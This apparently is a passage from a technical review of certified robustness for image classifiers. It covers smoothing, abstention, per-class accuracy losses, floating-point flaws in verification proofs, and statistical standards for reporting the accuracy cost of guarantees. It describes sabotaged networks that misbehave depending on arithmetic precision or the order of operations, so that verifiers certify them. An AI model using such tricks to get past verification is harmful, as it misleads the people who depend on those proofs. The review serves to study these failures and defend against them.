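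Lin and colleagues propose running the network once and estimating from that run how noise would affect its answer. Their method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices. However, it treats part of the network as linear near the image and then samples from an approximate distribution of class probabilities. The confidence interval covers only the error from that sampling, so the certificate also depends on the approximation being good. They offer a theoretical justification for the approximation, but it is an assumption that ordinary smoothing doesn't need.

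### Abstention

A smoothed classifier can also decline to answer. In the usual procedure, it abstains when its cautious estimate of the winning label's probability is below one half (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, 2021).

Some abstentions come from taking too few samples. If 55 of 100 noisy copies get the label "cat", the cautious estimate at an error rate of one in a thousand is only about 40%, so the classifier abstains. If 5,500 of 10,000 copies get that label, the estimate is about 53%, and the classifier can answer.

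Other abstentions come from a shortcut in the procedure, which doesn't estimate the runner-up's share separately. Suppose 45% of the copies are labelled "cat", 30% "dog" and the rest are spread over other classes. "Cat" wins clearly, but its share is below one half, so the classifier abstains however many copies it draws. Estimating the share for "dog" separately would give a certified radius of about 0.2σ.

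A deterministic system can also abstain, if its developer acts only on certified answers. With the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, up to 36% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs would then have to be handled some other way. An attacker could raise that share by moving images towards a decision boundary, which may leave their labels unchanged but shrink the certified radius until the system abstains.

Certified accuracy counts a refusal the same as a wrong answer, though the two can have very different consequences. If a radiologist looks at every scan the classifier declines, a refusal takes up the radiologist's time. But if the classifier in a self-driving car declines at a junction, there is no person to make the decision instead.

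### Uneven losses across classes

Smoothing can reduce accuracy far more for some classes than for others. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and measured accuracy on each class after smoothing.

| Noise σ | Least accurate class (%) | Most accurate class (%) | Average certified radius of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 |
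| 0.5 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 |
| 2.0 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 1.40 |

At σ = 1.0, one smoothed classifier recognised 68% of the ships and 22% of the cats, while an ordinary network without smoothing ranged from 78% to 96% across classes. The certified radii of the correct answers grew throughout, so someone who looked only at those would see steady improvement.

The cause is partly geometric. Suppose inputs lie on a line, and a network labels everything between −1 and 1 "cat" and everything else "dog". With noise of σ = 1, the network labels noisy copies of an input at 0.95 "dog" slightly more often than "cat", because the noise moves copies past both ends of the cat region. The smoothed classifier's cat region therefore shrinks to about ±0.93. At σ = 1.5, even an input at 0, the middle of the region, has only 49.5% of its noisy copies labeled "cat", so the smoothed classifier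 never outputs "cat". Mohapatra and colleagues proved that shrinking also happens in many dimensions when other classes surround a region and the noise is large enough.

Training on noisy images greatly reduces the differences in accuracy between classes. Without it, at least three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero at σ = 0.5, while one had 98%. But Mohapatra and colleagues also constructed data on which noisy training enlarges one class and shrinks another. The CIFAR-10 classifiers predate diffusion denoising, which makes the noise much less harmful and may narrow the differences between classes. The geometry applies to any smoothed classifier, so accuracy by class is worth reporting for newer systems too.

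### Benefits that clean accuracy misses

Certified training sometimes helps with changes that the specification doesn't cover. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on digits and photographs with artificial damage. Certified networks generally performed better than ordinary ones on images with blur, noise and pixelation, sometimes by a large margin, but worse on images with altered brightness or contrast. A likely reason is that a change in brightness shifts every pixel in the same direction, which takes the image far outside the region where training made the network stable.

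Adversarial training gives some of the same benefits as certified training, but which method works better depends on how the image is changed. Reducing a digit to its outlines hurt performance less after certified training, while adding a stripe hurt it less after adversarial training.

The CIFAR-10 gains are harder to interpret than the MNIST ones because Mao and colleagues divided accuracy on damaged images by accuracy on clean ones. Suppose damage lowers an ordinary network's accuracy from 91% to 64% and a certified network's from 54% to 43%. The certified network keeps 80% of its accuracy and the ordinary one 70%, but the ordinary network still classifies many more damaged images correctly. On MNIST the clean accuracies are nearly equal, so the ratio allows a fair comparison.

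Certified training may also improve accuracy under attack. On MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS reached 94.66%, compared with 93.83% for standard adversarial training and 95.02% for EDAC. Certified training makes a network much more robust than ordinary training does, but a developer who only wants to do well in attack tests can get at least as much robustness from good adversarial training. However, attack tests may be more informative on certified networks because fewer of their neurons switch on or off near an image. This makes the loss smoother and harmful changes easier to find, so a failed attack is better evidence that no harmful change exists.

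### Does a certificate provide security?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. The certified radius is a distance from the starting image within which the model's label doesn't change. Researchers often describe it as the distance within which no adversarial example exists, but the starting image may itself be an adversarial example.

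Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a cat by a distance of 0.6, enough that the network labels it "dog". The user receives only the altered photograph and computes a certified radius of 0.3 around it. The certificate is valid because the network labels every image within that radius "dog", but the attack has already succeeded.

A good reply is that distance is the same in both directions. A user who knows that no attacker can move an image by more than 0.25 also knows that the original lies within 0.25 of the received photograph. A certificate with radius 0.3 around that photograph covers the original, so the network would have given it the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays constant when the attacker has a known limit.

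Whether a user can know the limit on an attacker's changes is still disputed. An attacker who uploads files to a website can change them as much as they like, and may care only that nobody notices. The attacker in the example went further than 0.25. Cullen and colleagues point out that certified radii are often too small to cover every change that people would overlook.

They also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences, which would make certification "security theater". This is a prediction about how people behave, and they call for research on it. It is a reason to describe certificates carefully, but not to doubt the proofs.

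Their more technical concern is that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a published radius of 0.3 knows that searching any closer would waste time. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

### Attacks outside the specification

An attacker can also choose a kind of change that the norm measures badly. If a CIFAR-10 photograph is half black and half white, divided by a vertical edge, moving it sideways by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 colour values, across the full brightness range. A person would hardly notice the change, but its ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, almost twenty times a certified radius of 0.5.

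Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker can exploit the mismatch between norms. For a full-size ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 certificate of radius 0.5 doesn't cover changing every value by one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

Robustness certificates of this kind also don't cover attacks on other parts of the system, such as copying the model or planting a hidden behaviour during training.

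### Certified answers that are wrong

Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers are also certified. Murray's results for a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 allow an estimate. Attacks changed the label of at least 33.4% of the test images, and another 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked, which leaves 46.1% certified. Only 35.95% of the test images were both certified and correctly labelled, so more than a fifth of the certified answers were wrong.

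On CIFAR-10, a user who treated a certificate as a sign of correctness would have been wrong roughly one time in five. On MNIST, there were almost no certified mistakes. This network is simple and has no convolutions, and a more accurate classifier would probably make fewer certified mistakes.

Probabilistic certificates add sampling errors of their own, and an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly can wait for a lucky sample.

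Developers can reduce this problem with little loss of certified radius. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies, of which 80% agree, the certified radius is 0.828 at an error rate of one in a thousand and about 0.820 at one in a million. A developer who already draws that many copies has little reason to accept the higher error rate.

### How rounding can void a proof

A computer usually stores each number in a network with a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, prove statements about an ideal network that never rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, was an early demonstration that rounding can invalidate these proofs. They searched for images almost exactly at the edge of the permitted change, where a tiny rounding error could change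 the network's label even though a complete verifier had declared the network robust.

In Murray's tests, even a formally verified Lipschitz certifier issued false certificates. Lipschitz certificates had seemed safer because they overestimate a network's sensitivity, which leaves some room for error. Murray easily found false certificates on three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, his search found none for any test image.

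The results changed when he altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and subtract its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes essentially cancel. But in the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1,000,000 are about 0.06 apart, so the computer rounds away much of the fine detail before the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certificates there.

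Rounding is therefore a small risk for a company that trains its own network but a larger one for a company that buys a network for its certificate, because the seller can choose the weights.

A certifier can allow for rounding, but it then issues fewer certificates. With Murray's correction, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were certified, whether or not the network labelled them correctly, fell by 27.2 points. The share both certified and correct fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, and measuring the network's actual rounding before deployment raised it to 27.52%. The loss was small on the other five networks in the main comparison. Running the CIFAR-10 network in the more precise 64-bit format eliminated the loss but slowed computation. Researchers normally assume exact arithmetic when they report certified accuracy, so their figures leave out this loss.

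Even Murray's system has this kind of gap. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, but the certifier he ran is a separate Python program with no machine-checked proof.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

The order of additions can also matter. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 1. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers and working from left to right gets 0, because it can't store 16,777,217 and rounds it back down. If it does the subtraction before adding 1, it gets the right answer. Software often picks the order for speed, so the same network can give slightly different results on different machines.

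Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a digit classifier trained to be robust and added a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. Depending on the result, the network works normally or gives the wrong label. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it received images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten, because the software added the numbers in a different order.

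Szász and colleagues then gave these networks to eight verifiers, some of them in several configurations. Every verifier missed the version that depends on precision and the hardest of the versions that depend on the order of additions. That hardest version never misbehaved in the eight environments the researchers tried, but some possible order would make it misbehave. The verifiers included MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues used for their benchmark.

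These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and nothing suggests that ordinary training produces anything similar. But they show that a proof about the ideal network doesn't limit what a malicious supplier's product does on a particular machine.

Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations in advance and having the verifier follow both exactly, but they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. Networks that compute with whole numbers would avoid most of the difficulty, since whole-number addition gives the same result in any order as long as the numbers fit in the available bits. A proof that follows one order of floating-point operations applies only to that set-up, so replacing the graphics processor, updating the software or changing the number of images processed at once could require a new proof.

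## What should a fair report of the price contain?

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP classifier is 24, 37 or 45 points less accurate on clean images, depending on which alternative a researcher compares it with. Readers can judge such a figure only if they know how the researcher arrived at it. The table lists nine things to publish with the figure. "Published" marks an item researchers have already proposed, "partly" one they have proposed or practised in a narrower form, and "inference" one that follows from the measurement errors described so far.

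| What to report | Error it prevents | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| The exact property, norm and radius, and whether the guarantee is deterministic, probabilistic or dependent on a model of the environment | Ranking guarantees of different strength by lost accuracy alone | Inference |
| The loss against at least two comparison models | Making the loss look small by choosing a weak alternative | Partly |
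| The data, computing time and tuning trials each system had, kept equal where possible | Mistaking the effect of extra images or tuning for an effect of the guarantee | Partly |
| The whole trade-off curve, with settings chosen on validation data | Mistaking a move along the curve, or a lucky test score, for progress | Published |
| Both accuracies, the difference in points and the ratio of errors | Hiding a large relative rise in errors on an easy dataset | Inference |
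| How often the uncertified system breaks the property | Presenting an undemanding guarantee as a cheap one | Inference |
| The average and spread over several seeds, with failed runs counted | Reporting only the lucky runs | Partly |
| The time needed to train, tune and verify, and to certify one new answer | Overlooking costs that accuracy does not measure | Partly |
| What the proof assumes about arithmetic, hardware and surroundings | Applying a proof about an idealised system to the deployed one | Inference |

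Kaulen and colleagues make the most developed proposal, which is to compare methods by their Pareto fronts after giving each method the same number of tuning trials. They gave those trials only to certified methods, but a fair measure of lost capability requires them for the ordinary network too. Bunzel compared each robust model with two kinds of ordinary model, and Altstidl and colleagues asked for separate results with and without generated images, but neither proposal was about the capability lost in obtaining a proof. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, recommends publishing a standard error with every score and, when comparing models, the differences between their scores.

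*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much harm choosing settings on the test data can do. The simulation had 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than a set tolerance allowed. Testing every candidate on the same data and releasing any that passed let a harmful model through in 97.5% of trials. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The effect in certified training is probably smaller, because networks from one tuning search resemble each other, whereas the simulated candidates had independent errors.

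To count failed runs, researchers must define failure before the experiment. Otherwise they may keep a collapsed network because its certified accuracy is high, or drop a poor one because its result looks like an accident. The simplest policy is to include every run in the average and list the failures next to it.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no cost"

Suppose an agent completes eight of ten tasks without a guarantee and seven of ten with one. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a developer couldn't justifiably report no loss of capability on that basis, because with ten tasks per agent, even a drop from eight to three would miss the usual threshold for significance.

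*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) likewise notes that a confidence interval containing zero is not evidence that two methods perform alike. The review *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* explains that a study can miss a real difference because it has too few participants or because its test cannot detect the difference. Using an easy dataset such as MNIST creates the second problem.

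Treating a failure to find harm as proof of safety also rewards poor measurement. Zhang and colleagues consider a new model that is really 20 points worse than the old one, with a tolerance of 5 points and a standard error of 10. They calculate that a rule that releases the model unless the measured harm is statistically significant would release it 56% of the time, or 81% of the time if the standard error were 20 points.

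A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that the loss is small. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses a margin M, the largest loss that would be acceptable. They then measure d, the guaranteed system's score minus the comparison model's, and claim that the loss is below M only if:

> lower end of the 95% interval for d > −M

In the example with a standard error of 10 points, Zhang and colleagues find that a test of this kind (with a slightly less strict interval) would pass the harmful model less than once in a thousand tries.

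Medical researchers use such tests when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial called CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic in children with pneumonia. The difference in outcomes was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The trial established non-inferiority because the whole interval was within its margin of 8 points. The same data would not have established non-inferiority with a margin of 3 points, even though the interval contains zero.

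The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, and anyone who picks it after seeing the data can always pass. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses 2 points for accuracy and says that a margin should come from the smallest difference of practical interest or from a tolerance already stated. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) uses the larger of half the benefit of an established method and twice the noise in the starting model's score. Basing the margin on noise seems unwise for measuring the price of a guarantee, because a noisier test gets a more lenient margin, which again rewards poor measurement.

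A generous margin can still be reasonable. The review *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* notes that a safer treatment may be acceptable even if it is slightly less effective. A developer might likewise accept slightly lower capability in exchange for a guarantee, but should say so before running the test.

### RevGuard: 46 successes against 46

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind on agents that edit documents. Its system turns an instruction such as "change the title" into a contract that specifies which files the agent may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages it must keep. Ordinary software checks each edit and saves it only if it obeys the contract. In one version a language model writes the contract, and in the other a second model also reviews it. Both versions enforce contracts, so the comparison measures the capability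 lost by adding the review, not the capability lost through enforcement.

Each version attempted 48 episodes (12 tasks, two editing models and two repeats) and succeeded in 46. Two episodes succeeded only with the review and two only without it. The observed difference is therefore zero, and the usual significance test gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible. But the 95% interval runs from −8.33 to 10.42 points, so the data are compatible with a loss larger than the 5-point margin Chen and colleagues were willing to accept, and they did not establish non-inferiority. Their plan had not specified whether the observed difference or the whole interval had to clear the margin. They report that the difference clears it, but base their conclusion on the interval.

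Their next experiment suggests this caution was right. On 30 new tasks with three editing models, agents with reviewed contracts succeeded in 151 of 180 episodes and agents with unreviewed ones in 161, a loss of 5.6 percentage points, slightly more than the earlier margin. Chen and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only, because one reviewed contract failed during setup and their plan required every setup to be complete before they tested anything else. They kept the failure in the results and did not rerun the episode.

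If the two versions are equally good, the first experiment should have been large enough that the margin was about 2.8 standard errors wide, to give an 80% chance of establishing this. This rough figure is the sum of 1.96 for the 95% interval and 0.84 for the 80% chance.

> standard error in the experiment: (10.42 + 8.33) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 4.8 points
>
> standard error needed: 5 / 2.8 ≈ 1.8 points
>
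> episodes needed: 48 × (4.8 / 1.8)² ≈ 340

Each version would need about 340 episodes, spread over around 85 tasks instead of 12. Running the same 12 tasks seven times as often would not be enough, because repeats of a task tend to succeed or fail together. *evalci* (2026) cites work showing that standard errors can more than triple after correction for repeats.

The figure of 340 is uncertain because it depends on how often the two versions differ, and they differed in only four episodes. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 800. The figure also assumes that the review does not lower success. If the review lowers success by 2 points, only 3 points of the margin are left and the number rises to about 950. If it lowers success by 5 points or more, non-inferiority is false and no number of episodes would establish it.

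The obstacle to a larger test was finding suitable documents, not money. An episode cost about 8 cents, so 680 of them would have cost less than $60. Chen and colleagues needed 28 document collections, but they screened 240 candidates and found 17. They later reached 28, but a storage failure made that run unusable under their own rules. In a last screen of 186 candidates, they found three.

### A completed report for one classifier

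The next table applies the standard to the MTL-IBP network that Mao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 8/255. The network has 54.28% clean accuracy. The trade-off curve comes from the separate search by Kaulen and colleagues.

| Item | Published result | Not supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Deterministic. No ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 alters the label. Certified accuracy is 35.41% | – |
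| Comparison models, same design | Ordinary training: 91.27% clean, a loss of 36.99 points. Adversarial training: 78.71%, a loss of 24.43 points | Larger or pretrained models |
| Ratio of errors | 5.24 against ordinary training, 2.15 against adversarial training | – |
| Data and tuning | Same training photographs for all three. Grid search for the certified network | Tuning of the ordinary network |
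| Trade-off curve (clean / certified, %) | 58.82 / 32.55, 55.03 / 34.72 and 51.87 / 35.74, chosen on the test set | Exact figures for settings chosen on validation data |
| Violations without a proof | Attacks change at least 54% of the adversarially trained network's correct answers | The ordinary network's rate |
| Seeds | Three runs: 53.72% clean (standard deviation 0.49), 35.23% certified (0.18) | Number of failed runs, and other seeds for the ordinary network |
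| Computing time | Training 6.1 hours, verifying the test set 15.6 hours. Adversarial training 17.8 hours | Tuning time, and training time for the ordinary network |
| Assumptions | MN-BaB verifier, up to 1,000 seconds per photograph | Any allowance for rounding, and the precision and order of operations in use |

Other papers supply the missing figures for the second row. The network is 41.7 points less accurate than a WideResNet trained on the same photographs and 45.3 points less accurate than the pretrained DINOv3 network.

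Most of the other gaps, such as the lack of reported tuning for the ordinary network and the use of the test set to choose settings, probably make the loss look too small. Averaging over the three seeds raises the loss from 37.0 to 37.6 points. Poor tuning of the certified network would make the loss look too large, but Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP at this radius and got almost the same two accuracies.

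The choice of verifier hardly affects the result. When Mao and colleagues checked CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255 with a second complete verifier, the two verifiers gave different results for 9 of 10,000. But both work on the same principles, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, such as ignoring rounding.

The easiest gap to close is the ordinary network's violation rate. It requires only an attack on a network that already exists.

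### A shorter version for a shielded agent

For a shielded agent, the report can be shorter, but it has to describe the model of the environment on which the guarantee depends. It should contain:

- the forbidden states or the cost limit, whether the limit holds in every run or on average, and the evidence that the model covers the real system
- the reward of the shielded agent and of the best unconstrained agent, after equal training and with equal access to the model
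- the unconstrained agent's violation rate, and how often the shield intervenes
- violations during training as well as afterwards
- the reward at two or more limits, if the limit is adjustable, so that readers can estimate the shadow price
- the number of seeds, an interval for the difference in reward, and the number of runs that never learned the task

Rewards should appear as raw scores, not percentages.

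For Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor, a fair report on the TD3 agent with random replacement would give a loss of 0.08 against the best unshielded agent, with ten seeds and no recorded violations by either agent. It would have to leave blank the evidence that the model fits a physical drone and the score of an unshielded agent given the same equations of motion to practise with.

### Is full reporting too expensive?

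A full set of trade-off curves takes a lot of computing. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 alone, Kaulen and colleagues spent about 1,250 hours tuning four methods and 1,600 hours verifying the results, which would take four months on a single graphics processor. If journals demanded this of every paper, small research groups could not publish in the field.

Most of the standard takes far less computing. Stating the specification, reporting both accuracies and counting failed runs take none. The 300 trials for plain IBP took 159 hours, and an ordinary training step takes about half as long as an IBP step, so a fair search of 300 trials for the ordinary network would take about 80 hours. That is less than 3% of the total, and the search affects every estimate of capability loss based on the benchmark.

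The curves can also be rougher. After half of the trials, the area under the front was between 92% and 99% of its final value, depending on the method and dataset. The 92% was for SABR on TinyImageNet, where better tuning had made the largest difference. Kaulen and colleagues advise shortening the verifier's time limit before cutting trials, because cutting trials harms the results more. Researchers who propose a new method could reasonably publish a few points on its curve, with settings chosen on validation data, while benchmark maintainers run the full search.

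A longer report also gives its author more numbers to choose from. A company that measures its capability loss against four comparison models can put only the smallest loss in its press release. The remedy is to name the main comparison before running the experiment, just as the margin in a non-inferiority test is set in advance.

### Is one summary number ever justified?

The area under the Pareto front combines clean and certified accuracy in one number. It works well for guiding an automated search but is less suitable for ranking methods. At 8/255, the area was 0.213 for plain IBP and 0.203 for MTL-IBP, so the older method ranks higher. But a user who wants the highest certified accuracy would choose MTL-IBP, whose best network on that measure has 51.87% clean and 35.74% certified accuracy, compared with 50.98% and 35.35% for IBP. IBP has the larger area because its front extends to higher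 clean accuracies, which this user doesn't need.

One number is justified when a particular decision settles how to weigh the two accuracies. Suppose a company expects attackers to alter a share a of its photographs, and every mistake does the same harm. It can then compare networks by their expected accuracy:

> expected accuracy = (1 − a) · clean accuracy + a · accuracy under attack

For the MTL-IBP network in the completed report, the company can safely use the certified accuracy of 35.41% as the second figure. If every attack on the ordinary network succeeds, the two networks do equally well when:

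> 54.28 · (1 − a) + 35.41 · a = 91.27 · (1 − a)

The solution is a ≈ 0.51, so the certified network is better only if attackers alter more than half of the photographs. Compared with the adversarially trained network, the certified network is better once attackers alter about 41% of the photographs, if the company counts only proven robustness. If the company accepts attack tests for both networks, their accuracies under attack are almost equal, at 36.02% and 35.93%, and the adversarially trained network is better unless attackers alter nearly every photograph.
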